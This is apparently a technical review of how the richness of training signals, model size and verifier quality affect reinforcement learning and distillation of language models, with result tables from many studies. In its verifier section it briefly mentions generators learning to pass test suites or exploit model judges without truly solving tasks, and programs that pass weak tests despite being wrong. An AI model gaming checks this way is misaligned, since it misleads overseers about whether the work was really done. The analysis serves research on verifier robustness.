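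| Reward | Accuracy at rank 1 | Accuracy with full training |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Process (at its peak) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Teacher's score for every token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

The required rank did not rise with the density of the reward. (The accuracy of models trained on the process reward later fell to zero, because they wrote ever more steps and stopped giving answers.) But the test was weak. It used only 100 problems, so each accuracy is uncertain by about 5 points. The runs were also short, with 1,600 rollouts of at most 1,536 tokens each, or about 2.5 million tokens per run. Tan and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on a model of similar size can store at least 2.3 million bits. Even if the teacher's scores had supplied a full bit per token, they would barely have filled the smallest adapter, so these runs could hardly have shown a rise in the required rank.

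More trainable parameters can even lower accuracy. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the hardest DeepMath problems. Accuracy was 79.3 percent at rank 1 and 73.1 percent at rank 64, then fell to 4.7 percent at rank 128. Too little information in the reward would explain why accuracy levelled off, but not why it collapsed. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse when it tuned the learning rate for each rank, so the likely cause is unstable training under Kazakov and Javat's fixed settings.

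A small adapter may also be able to hold a skill that it could not have learned through direct training. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) presents a way to prove how well a trained model will do on new problems. The proof is useful only if the changes made by training fit into a few kilobytes. The lab achieved this for a 4-billion-parameter model in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries by training a teacher with no limit on the number of parameters, then distilling its skill into a tiny adapter. Training the adapter directly with RLVR instead lowered the guaranteed accuracy by about 15 percent on average. The adapter had room for the skill in both cases, so the lab attributes the difference to the sparse reward, which made the skill harder to find.

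### Thin rewards or stored knowledge

Two explanations fit the success of small adapters. One is that outcome rewards provide too little information to use a large model's full capacity, as stated in premise 1, so most of its parameters stay unchanged. The other is that rewards only need to steer a model towards knowledge it already gained in pretraining. Morris and colleagues suggest something like this for GSM8K, where a model may only need to change its style, such as by writing longer answers. The two explanations differ most in their predictions about the effect of a richer signal.

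| What the model starts with | If rewards are too thin | If rewards only steer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge it has stored but seldom uses | Outcome rewards recover a little, richer signals much more | Outcome rewards recover most of it |
| No knowledge of the facts | Outcome rewards fail, and a richer signal can teach them | Outcome rewards fail, because there is nothing to steer towards |
| No ability to perform the skill | Denser rewards can build it | Denser rewards also fail, unless the model has the component skills |

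The evidence on stored knowledge suggests that training steers a model towards facts it already holds. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions directly, without writing out any reasoning, and rewarded only correct answers. None of the tested facts appeared in the training questions, yet accuracy rose by an average of about 27 percent relative to the original models. Given up to 256 attempts per question, the original models could usually find the facts that the trained models gave at once. Training had made those facts easier to reach, mainly for answers that the model already gave fairly often. It brought no real improvement on SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions that the models answered correctly only about 4 or 5 percent of the time.

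In the same experiment, with the same kind of reward, accuracy on one set of questions rose by 12.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, 16.6 for one with 14 billion, 14.1 for one with 32 billion and 15.0 for one with 72 billion. The gains did not shrink as the models got larger, which suggests that thin rewards are not increasingly wasted on large models. The experiment didn't test whether a richer signal would have helped the largest model more.

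The evidence for premise 1 is much stronger when a model has to learn new facts. Tan and colleagues planted secret codes in the training data of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which could answer questions about them only by memorizing them. Imitation, the richer signal, stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit codes and 60 percent of that in eight-digit codes. Reinforcement learning, with the same adapter and the same questions, stored none of either, so it left available capacity unused.

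A model cannot learn a code from rewards until it happens to guess it, which is a more specific cause than a low number of bits per rollout. Random guessing finds an eight-digit code once in 100 million tries, and each further digit makes a correct guess ten times rarer. Even for a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training data, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 answers were correct. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves more generally that, in the worst case, a method that learns from outcome rewards may need exponentially many of them to improve much on the model it started from.

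Skills are harder to classify, because a model may have all the parts of a skill and still almost never combine them correctly. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied both the starting model and the density of the reward. They used one competition problem, which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved in 3.9 percent of its attempts. Their starting models were this model and two copies of it, one trained to give the right answer and the other to avoid it. They compared an outcome reward with a dense one that gave credit for any of five steps towards the solution.

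| Starting model | Before | After outcome reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to give the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained to avoid the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The middle row supports the thin-reward explanation, since the unmodified model had enough capacity to solve the problem and lacked only a signal that would lead it to the solution. The bottom row is weaker evidence for steering than it appears, because the third model did learn some of the steps under the dense reward, and a model trained to avoid an answer is different from one that never had the skill. The models were also trained and tested on the same problem, with steps chosen to fit it, so the experiment shows that dense rewards can help a model find one particular solution, but not that they can teach a general skill.

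In a simpler task, where the model had to produce one exact film quotation, how often it already produced the quotation before training mattered more than its size. With an outcome reward, a 7-billion-parameter model that started at 3.5 percent reached 99.9 percent, while a newer 8-billion-parameter model that started at zero stayed there. Kazakov and Javat found a similarly large gap on hard mathematics among three models with about 8 billion parameters each. Their best low-rank adapter brought Qwen3 to 79.3 percent, but the same procedure brought Llama 3.1 to only 2.7 percent and Apertus to 2.3 percent. Qwen3 had trained on more than twice as much text as the others, but the models also differ in design and in the kind of text they trained on, so the cause is uncertain.

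### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The missing experiment would vary model size, prior knowledge and signal density together. Researchers could pretrain models of several sizes on the same text, insert a new skill at a known frequency, as Huang and colleagues did, and leave the skill out of a second set of models. They would then train every model on the same problems with an outcome reward, a process reward or worked answers, and test it on new problems that require the skill. Using adapters of several ranks would show how much capacity each signal used, provided the runs were long enough to fill the smallest adapters.

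If outcome rewards are too thin for large models, the advantage of richer signals and the rank needed to absorb them should both grow with model size. If rewards only steer a model toward skills from its pretraining, richer signals should help mainly where the skill was missing, and add little for models of any size that were exposed to it in pretraining. Clay and colleagues come closest to this design, but they compared models from different generations on one quotation and one problem. Tan and colleagues compared a rich signal with a thin one on facts that were certainly new to the model, but only in a model with half a billion parameters. Neither experiment tests whether a thin signal leaves more of a large model unused than of a small one, which is the part of premise 1 that the argument needs.

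## Whether richer signals need more capable models

Testing premise 2 takes four training runs: a small model and a large one, each trained once on a poor signal and once on a richer one. If P(c, s) is the performance of a model with capacity c on signal s, the gain from the richer signal is

G(c) = P(c, rich) − P(c, poor)

and the interaction between signal and size is G(large) − G(small). Premise 2 predicts a positive interaction. If it is zero, better supervision helps every model equally, and if it is negative, weak models benefit most. The same four numbers bear on premise 1. Rearranging them gives the benefit of extra size under the rich signal minus the benefit of extra size under the poor one, so a positive value also means that a poor signal wastes part of the larger model.

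Whether a richer signal helps large models more than small ones can depend on how the gain is measured. If it raises a small model's score from 2 to 4 percent and a large model's from 20 to 30 percent, the large model gains more percentage points, but only the small model doubles its score. The most convincing evidence that richer signals need more capable models is a signal that harms small models and helps large ones, because that pattern holds on any scale.

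### Extra targets during training

*ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026) makes this comparison on a paper-folding puzzle. A program lists the folds of a square sheet, a punch goes through the folded stack, and the network must predict which cells of the original sheet have holes. The poorer signal is the correct answer alone. The richer one adds the exact state of the sheet after each fold, which extra output layers must predict from the network's internal activations. The networks were trained on programs of one to four folds and tested on programs of five to eight. The table gives means and standard deviations over five random seeds.

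| Parameters | Answers only | Answers and exact states | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 41.9 ± 3.1% | 41.9 ± 2.7% | 0.0 |
| 11.2 million | 54.0 ± 1.6% | 54.5 ± 2.3% | 0.4 |
| 26 million | 54.6 ± 3.6% | 62.8 ± 1.9% | 8.2 |

With five runs per condition, the standard error of the gain at 26 million parameters is about 1.8 points, so a gain of 8.2 is unlikely to be chance. The richer signal also did better in all five seeds at that size. The difference in gain between the smallest and largest networks has a standard error of about 2.6 points and is still clearly positive. But the gains at the two smaller sizes are indistinguishable from zero, so the whole trend depends on one model size, which is not enough to extrapolate a curve.

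Training length is a bigger worry. These runs were shorter than those in the main experiment, where networks with 11.2 million parameters reached 65.1 percent from answers alone and 66.7 percent with exact states. With longer training, then, a smaller network beat the best score in the table using answers alone. The 26-million-parameter networks were trained only on the short schedule, so part of their 8.2-point gain may come from faster early learning and would shrink with more training.

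It is also unclear which part of the signal helped. Gokul and Meher tried random and scrambled states as controls, but only in networks with an older method of encoding token positions, where even the exact states made almost no difference. In a single-seed test, supervising one step per program worked as well as supervising every step. *ORION* is a clear but narrow case of a positive interaction, and its largest network is about 300 times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter models common in research on reasoning.

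An older result from computer vision supports the same conclusion. In *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues cut photographs into nine patches, shuffled them, and trained networks to identify which shuffle from a fixed list had been used. Lengthening the list from 100 shuffles to 10,000 makes the puzzle harder and doubles the information in each label, from 6.6 to 13.3 bits. When they reused the networks to recognize objects, training with the longer list had raised the score by 5 points for ResNet-50 but by only 1.9 for AlexNet. They concluded that networks need higher capacity to exploit harder tasks. In their standard forms, however, ResNet-50 has many more layers than AlexNet but fewer parameters (about 26 million against 61 million), so capacity here cannot mean the number of parameters.

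Harder tasks did not always help. When the same team trained networks to restore colour to grey photographs, varying the difficulty changed the scores by only about 2 points. They suggest that fine colour distinctions matter little for recognizing objects.

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) tested the widest range of model sizes in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*. They trained language models on at least 91 billion tokens of code to predict either the next token, as usual, or the next four at once. The table gives the share of basic Python problems each model solved on a single attempt.

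| Parameters | Next token | Next four tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8% | 1.0% | −0.8 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7% | 3.0% | −1.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8% | 7.4% | +0.6 |
| 3 billion | 11.1% | 12.7% | +1.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9% | 26.0% | +2.1 |
| 13 billion | 26.0% | 30.5% | +4.5 |

The effect changes from a loss to a gain between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Above that point, whether the gain grows with model size depends on how it is measured, since the relative gains fluctuate (9, 14, 9 and 17 percent). Part of the harm to small models may come from the design, because Gloeckle and colleagues removed three ordinary layers to offset the parameters in the extra outputs, and small models have fewer layers to spare.

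The same paper also reports a result in the opposite direction. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 1 million to 1 billion parameters on children's stories, then tested whether they could complete an invented name that had already appeared in the story. Predicting two tokens at once greatly helped models with 30 million parameters or fewer. The advantage disappeared at 100 million parameters because those models learned the skill from ordinary next-token prediction. More training can also remove the advantage. On school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model that predicted two tokens did better than the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of training text, but worse after 500 billion.

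A richer signal therefore seems to help most when a model can learn a skill but hasn't yet learned it from the poorer signal. If so, the gain would rise with capability and then fall, and an experiment could find a positive or negative interaction between signal richness and capability, depending on the range of capability its models cover.

### Demonstrations from much stronger teachers

Developers often train a small model, the student, to imitate the written reasoning of a large one, the teacher. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better teachers produce better students, using ten students and 7,500 mathematics problems. One teacher wrote short solutions, and the other, a reasoning model of the same size, wrote long ones in which it reconsidered and checked its steps. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores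 on five mathematics tests.

| Student's parameters | Short solutions | Long solutions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | −4.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | −7.1 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | −3.1 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | +1.7 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | +4.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | +13.7 |

Llama students showed the same reversal, from −3.7 points at 1 billion parameters to +3.7 at 8 billion, but the 70-billion-parameter student gained no more than the 8-billion one. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion one lowered the smallest Qwen student's score by 3.5 points and raised the largest's by 6.5. Two of the five tests contain only 30 or 40 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little. Comparisons across sizes are also imperfect because the largest students trained only adapters, while the smaller ones updated all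 their weights. Neither problem is likely to explain a reversal that appears in both model families.

Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack knowledge of the subject. Long solutions harmed a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics much less than a general model of the same size, which suggests that capability matters as well as capacity. They also found that training changed the probabilities of words like "wait" and "but" more than those of other tokens. A weak student may learn to imitate the style of careful reasoning without being able to find its mistakes.

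Long solutions can still help small students when mixed with short ones. When Li and colleagues used one long solution for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9, better than with either kind alone. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the gap as an exception to the rule that stronger teachers are better, and explains that stronger teachers' solutions can be too long, too complex or too unfamiliar in style for a small student.

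### Feedback that the model has to interpret

In the method of Hübotter and colleagues, a model learns from written feedback by acting as its own teacher, so a weaker model also gets weaker teaching. They compared this method with outcome rewards on 131 contest programming problems. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters reached 48.8 percent with written feedback and 41.2 percent with outcome rewards. Smaller Qwen3 models gained only slightly from the feedback, and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with it than with outcome rewards. Combining the two signals slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter model but clearly helped one with 0.6 billion, probably because the smallest model's own corrections were unreliable and the crude but correct outcome rewards steadied its training.

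The content of the feedback helped independently of the number of scores it produced. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token-level corrections into a single score per answer, the 8-billion-parameter model still did better than with outcome rewards. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes another way to use critiques. The model revises its answer after reading a critique, then learns to give the improved answer on its first attempt. This method also depends on the model's ability to turn a critique into a better answer.

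*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) makes a particularly clean comparison, because its two methods use the same demonstrations but differ in how much the model must infer from them. In ordinary imitation, the model learns to reproduce the demonstrations. In self-distillation, the model makes predictions with a demonstration in its input, and those predictions become the training target for its own answers. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than imitation for a model with 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. The paper attributes the trend to larger models' greater ability to learn from examples in their input.

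### Where weaker models gain more

The strongest argument against premise 2 is that weak models need richer signals, which are only a convenience for strong ones. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model is trained with an outcome reward, the poorest signal in common use. A strong model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time solves the problem in about 60 percent of its attempts, so it has plenty to learn from. A weak model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so it learns almost nothing. A verifier that scored each step would approve the weak model's first step half the time, giving it much more frequent feedback to learn from.

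In an experiment by Clay and colleagues on a single competition problem, credit for each step again helped the model of intermediate strength most. It made a large difference to this model, which succeeded occasionally at the start, but almost none to the model that started out stronger and none to the one that never succeeded.

Written feedback can also help before a model first solves a problem. Hübotter and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model programming problems so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3 percent chance of producing a solution. An outcome reward scores all failed attempts the same, so until one succeeds, training on it is no better than repeated sampling. Training on written feedback from the failed attempts modestly reduced the average number of attempts needed, from 2,180 to 1,739, with each search capped at 2,750.

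A model can learn by imitation without first succeeding at the task itself. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that outcome rewards confine a model to problems its starting version could already solve, whereas distillation teaches it new patterns of reasoning. Its example is a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. If a model lacks a skill, worked answers at a suitable level can show it solutions that it might never find by searching.

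The best experimental evidence that richer signals help more capable models less comes from *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026). The paper tests self-distillation in which the teacher, a copy of the same model, reads a complete written solution while scoring the student's attempt. On three mathematics competitions, this raised the scores of Qwen3 models by 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 at 4 billion and only 0.14 at 8 billion.

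To find out why, Hossain and colleagues cut off failed attempts partway through and let the model continue. When it could see the solution, the smallest model reached the right answer in 77 percent of continuations, compared with 37 percent without it. The model with 4 billion parameters reached it in 67 percent with the solution and 50 percent without. The stronger model could correct more of its own mistakes without the solution, so seeing it helped less.

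The student also cannot learn some of the teacher's advantage. A teacher that has read the solution can favour the right next step even where nothing in the problem or the attempt so far points to it. The student must predict without knowing the solution, so the best it can do is average the teacher's predictions over all the solutions that might apply. Hossain and colleagues prove that this average is at least as uncertain as the teacher's predictions are on average. Training on such targets can therefore make a student more uncertain without making it more accurate.

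When Hossain and colleagues scored only attempts that reached the right answer, the gains over the untrained models were 3.6, 3.8 and 3.2 points, with almost no trend. The original method also did better at 8 billion parameters with four times as many training problems, with a gain of about 2.2 points. Most of these figures come from single training runs and tests of 30 problems each. They show that a full solution can become less useful as models grow, but much of the decline to 0.14 came from the specific method and the length of training.

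*Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) found a more positive trend with Qwen3 models of the same three sizes. Its method also uses a self-teacher with extra information, but varies the direction of the corrections where the model is uncertain. The table compares these results, with outcome rewards as the poorer signal.

| Richer signal | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-teacher with corrections in varying directions | +3.9 | +3.7 | +6.0 |
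| Self-teacher with a full solution, scoring mostly failed attempts | +2.5 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| Self-teacher scoring correct attempts only | +3.0 | +3.2 | +3.0 |

The interaction is positive in the first row, negative in the second and roughly zero in the third, so it cannot depend on model size alone. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* attributes its result to larger models being more accurate self-teachers, while Hossain and colleagues attribute theirs to stronger students needing the solution less. Both effects can influence a signal's value at once, because as a model improves, the signal contains less that the model lacks, but the model can use it better.

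*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) offers a similar explanation for its uneven results. The method trains a model on answers that the model has written and checked itself. The 8-billion-parameter model gained more than the 0.6-billion-parameter model in mathematics and coding, but less in science. Weak models may struggle to write or check good solutions, and strong ones may already solve many of the practice questions.

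### How much work the signal leaves to the learner

These results are easier to understand if we separate signals that a model has to interpret from signals that save it work. A model has to interpret critiques and error messages. It also has to interpret subtle targets, such as tokens several places ahead, which help only if it can learn the computation needed to predict them. Premise 2 holds fairly well for signals that need interpretation, and they can be worse than a bare score for a model that is too weak to use them.

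Step-by-step demonstrations are of the second kind, since someone else has already found the solution and broken it into steps. They help weak models most, provided each step is small enough. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) compares giving the self-teacher a full solution with giving it only the final answer. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the peak scores were within 0.2 points of each other. At 1.7 billion, the final answer alone was 1.76 points worse, so only the smallest model clearly needed the worked steps.

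Whether a signal needs a capable model depends on how a developer uses it. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, one method trained models to copy demonstrations, while the other had them interpret the same demonstrations as examples. The smallest model did better by copying. A long solution from a reasoning model involves both kinds of learning, because a model needs little skill to copy the decision to check a step but must be able to recognize an error to benefit from the check. More information can even harm capable models. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, reports that giving the teacher extra information reduced the accuracy of models trained to reason at length by up to 17 percent in relative terms, although the same information helped models trained only to follow instructions. The review attributes the harm to hints that presuppose the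 solution, which encourage the student to memorize it.

On this view, a model must be capable enough to do whatever work the signal leaves undone. With an outcome reward, it must find the solution itself. With a critique, it must work out the correction, and with a demonstration at the right level, it has little to do except follow. The poorest signal can therefore require more ability than a much richer one, so premise 2 fails as a general rule.

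The experiments on written feedback and self-distillation described here all used models with at most 14 billion parameters. The leading models of 2026 can readily interpret an error message, so how much they learn from feedback probably depends less on their ability to read it than on whether it is correct and contains something they couldn't have worked out themselves.

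## What makes one verifier better than another

Feedback is only as correct as the verifier that produces it. According to premise 3, a verifier that is good enough for a weak model fails for a strong one. But a verifier can be good in five ways, and a stronger generator threatens some of them more than others.

Verifiers differ in accuracy, discrimination, faithfulness, robustness, and the time and money each verdict takes. For a test suite that checks sorting programs, accuracy is how often its verdicts are right by its own standard, which is whether a program returns the expected outputs. Discrimination is how well its scores separate the generator's current answers, so an accurate suite that every new program passes no longer discriminates. Faithfulness is how much of what people wanted the standard covers. If all the test lists are short, a program that is too slow for long ones will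 pass. Robustness is whether the verdicts stay right once a generator trains to pass the suite, which can fail if the generator finds a way to pass without sorting anything.

*The Verification Horizon*, a paper from the Qwen Team, lists three qualities of a good verifier: scalability (whether it can produce enough signal for training), faithfulness and robustness. It counts false positives and false negatives as failures of faithfulness, so accuracy falls under that quality, and it mentions discrimination only when discussing reinforcement learning. The paper claims that most verifiers have only two of the three qualities. Unit tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they cover little of what people want from a program. Model judges also scale well and can assess much more, but a generator can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too slow to use at scale.

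This is a reasonable rule of thumb, though the team argues for it rather than measuring it, and each of these qualities comes in degrees. A proof checker takes little compute to run and is very hard to fool, so whether it has all three qualities depends on the statement it checks. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that the checker certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

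### Accuracy depends on the generator

A verifier can reject right answers or accept wrong ones, and how much each error matters depends on how often the generator is right. Suppose a verifier accepts 95 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. A weak generator that is right 20 percent of the time gives 200 right answers and 800 wrong ones in every 1,000. The verifier accepts 190 of the right answers and 80 of the wrong ones, so about 70 percent of the answers it accepts are right. It rejects 10 right answers and 720 wrong ones, so about 1 percent of the answers it rejects are right.

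A strong generator that is right 90 percent of the time gives 900 right and 100 wrong answers. The same verifier accepts 855 and 10 of them, so 99 percent of the accepted answers are right. It rejects 45 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so 33 percent of the rejected answers are right. In general, if the generator is right with probability r, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, then

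share of accepted answers that are right = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

share of rejected answers that are right = r(1 − a) / (r(1 − a) + (1 − r)(1 − b))

If a verifier's error rates stay fixed, its acceptances become more reliable and its rejections less reliable as the generator gets stronger. In this example, the verifier's overall accuracy rises from 91 to 94.5 percent, which hides the decline in the reliability of its rejections.

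The effect is larger at measured error rates. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker (a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer) rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. The table applies the formulas to these rates.

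| Verifier | Accepted answers that are right, weak generator | Accepted answers that are right, strong generator | Rejected answers that are right, weak generator | Rejected answers that are right, strong generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 99% | 1% | 33% |
| Rule-based checker | 100% | 100% | 3% | 48% |
| Language model | 38% | 96% | 6% | 69% |

If these rates stayed fixed, most of the answers that the language model rejected from a strong generator would be correct. The share can also be high in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected, of which 38.5 percent were correct. The checker had usually rejected these because of a difference in language, formatting or notation.

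In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) give a comparable example for acceptances. They had three models write ten programs for each of 1,253 programming-contest problems and used the contest sites' official verdicts to determine which were right. They then ran the programs on two existing test collections, TACO and CodeContests, and on their own, HardTests. The table shows, for the hardest problems, the share of accepted programs that were right.

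| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 11% | 24% | 58% |
| TACO | 18% | 34% | 63% |
| HardTests | 56% | 60% | 82% |

Among programs that passed the TACO tests, GPT-4o's were more than three times as likely to be correct as the smallest model's. But the tests' error rates also varied somewhat between models. The tests accepted 90 percent of the smallest model's correct programs and 75 percent of GPT-4o's. He et al. also suspect that less skilled programmers more often write programs that work but run too slowly, which limited tests tend to miss. Some of this difference may therefore come from the kinds of mistakes the models made, as well as from how often they were right.

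Other verifiers get worse as generators improve. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that language models acting as verifiers catch a smaller share of a strong generator's mistakes than of a weak one's. Suppose the verifier in the invented example accepts half of the strong generator's wrong answers instead of a tenth. It then accepts 855 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 94 percent of the accepted answers are right, still well above the 70 percent for the weak generator. But 47 percent of the answers it rejects are also right, so rejection no longer reliably identifies wrong answers.

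Even if the verifier accepted every wrong answer, 89.5 percent of the answers it accepted would be right. That is slightly worse than the generator's own 90 percent, so the verifier would be useless. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore misleading unless it is compared with the generator's accuracy.

False negatives can rise too. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three common rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99 percent of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they accepted only 86 percent of the right answers on average, and 78 percent on one of the harder problem sets. One checker accepted a smaller share of right answers from stronger models, because those models solved complicated problems whose answers the rules could not match to the reference. A checker's settings also matter.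 In another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

### Discrimination and saturation

Even an error-free verifier teaches a model nothing from a unanimous group, so discrimination depends on how often groups get mixed scores. If the verifier accepts each of G answers with probability p, the chance of mixed scores is 1 minus the chance of a unanimous group, or

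1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table gives this chance for groups of eight, along with the average number of rollouts needed to get one mixed group.

| Acceptance rate p | Chance of mixed scores | Rollouts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 8 |
| 0.9 | 57.0% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 104 |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | about 1,000 |

Once a model solves a problem 999 times in 1,000, it takes more than a hundred times as many rollouts to get a group with both successes and failures as when the model solved the problem half the time. Larger groups are a poor remedy, since a group would need 693 attempts to have an even chance of including both.

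Verifier errors can hide saturation. Suppose a generator is right 99.9 percent of the time and the verifier again accepts 95 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. It accepts about 95 percent of all answers, so about 34 percent of groups of eight get mixed scores, and the training signal appears useful. But 98 percent of the rejected answers are right, so nearly all the differences in score come from the verifier's mistakes. Counting mixed groups therefore shows how often a verifier scores answers differently, but not whether it favors the right ones.

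A judge that scores answers on a continuous scale rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, but the scores can be very close. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure discrimination by the variance of the scores across the answers a generator is likely to give. They measure accuracy as the share of answer pairs the judge ranks correctly. A judge could be perfectly accurate and still have almost no variance if it ranked every pair correctly but gave all the likely answers scores between 0.50 and 0.51.

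"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time a generator needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance of the judge's scores across that generator's answers, raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer, however accurate the judge is. The paper also proves that the best judge can differ from one generator to another, because a judge that separates one generator's likely answers may give nearly equal scores to another's.

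In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. They made a perfectly accurate judge with little variance by moving that model's scores closer together without changing their order. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59 to 66 percent of pairs of the generator's own answers correctly but had three to six times as much variance. A generator with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate judge than with less accurate ones. In the first rounds of training, one of the inaccurate judges worked better than the true preferences.

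The advantage did not last. With longer training on an inaccurate judge, improvement by the true standard levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Unlike the group-relative formula, the experiment's training method also did not divide by the standard deviation of each group's scores. That division would stretch a narrow range of scores, but it would stretch any errors in them just as much.

The Qwen Team similarly warns that a strict judge stalls reinforcement learning if it finds real faults in every program and gives them all low scores, even though those scores may be correct.

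### Why tasks have to get harder

Once a model has improved enough to solve every problem in a fixed training set, a more accurate verifier would not help, because a verifier that accepts every answer is already right. The model needs problems that it still sometimes fails.

The simplest way to find problems that a model solves only some of the time is to filter. DAPO, a widely used variant of the group-relative method, updates the model only on groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers, although the model has already used computation to write the others. Trainers can also select problems in advance. For one experiment, He and colleagues kept 4,989 problems for which a 4-billion-parameter model had written at least one passing and one failing program in five attempts. The selection suits only the model that was used to make it, so trainers have to repeat it as the model improves,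 and eventually a fixed collection has no suitable problems left.

Trainers must then find or make new tasks. Yang and colleagues survey systems in which one model proposes tasks and another tries to solve them, with the difficulty adjusted to the solver. Other systems build new environments, such as software for an agent to operate. Tasks that change with the model can expose weaknesses a fixed dataset no longer reveals, but they are useful only if they stay varied and solvable, and if something can check the answers.

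Harder tasks restore the differences between scores, but they are often harder to check accurately. In the contest experiment, 96 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed the TACO tests were right on the easiest problems, compared with 18 percent on the hardest. By the arithmetic above, much of that drop comes from the model being right less often. But the rule-based checkers themselves also did worse on harder mathematics, where they recognized fewer of the right answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with rule-based and model-based verifiers, and found that a strong model-based verifier matters much more when the training data are harder to verify.

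Harder tasks can replace a better verifier only where the answers stay easy to check. An extremely difficult contest math problem may still have a single number as its answer, but a large software project can't be checked by comparing it with a single number.

### Faithfulness and weak tests

*HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026, conference presentation) gives an example from a programming contest. A player stands on a row of squares of different heights and may step right as long as the next square is no higher. A program has to find the longest possible walk. The obvious program starts from every square and walks as far as it can. It finishes quickly with twenty squares, or with many squares of random heights, because the walks are short. With 100,000 squares in descending order, it takes about 5 billion steps and runs out of time. Tests without a long descending row accept this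 slow program, although the problem asks for a fast one.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) gives an early estimate of how common such failures are. In each of several problem collections, the researchers checked by hand one accepted program for each of 50 problems that a 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved. In APPS, 60 percent of these programs were wrong and another 10 percent were too slow. In the original version of CodeContests, 62 percent were wrong and 26 percent were too slow. Adding many more tests and removing problems with too few reduced the share of wrong programs to 4 percent, but 42 percent were too slow.

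With samples of 50, a figure like 60 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The programs also came from a weak model that made thousands of attempts per problem, which makes false positives more likely. Thin tests can fail this badly, but these rates don't apply to every generator.

To build HardTests, He and colleagues had a language model write some small test inputs directly. The model also wrote programs that generate large random inputs, and others that generate inputs designed to make plausible but flawed solutions fail. The researchers got the expected outputs by running up to eight human-written solutions to each problem and requiring two of them to agree on more than 90 percent of the inputs. The collection covers 26,600 problems and cost about $0.23 per problem in model fees.

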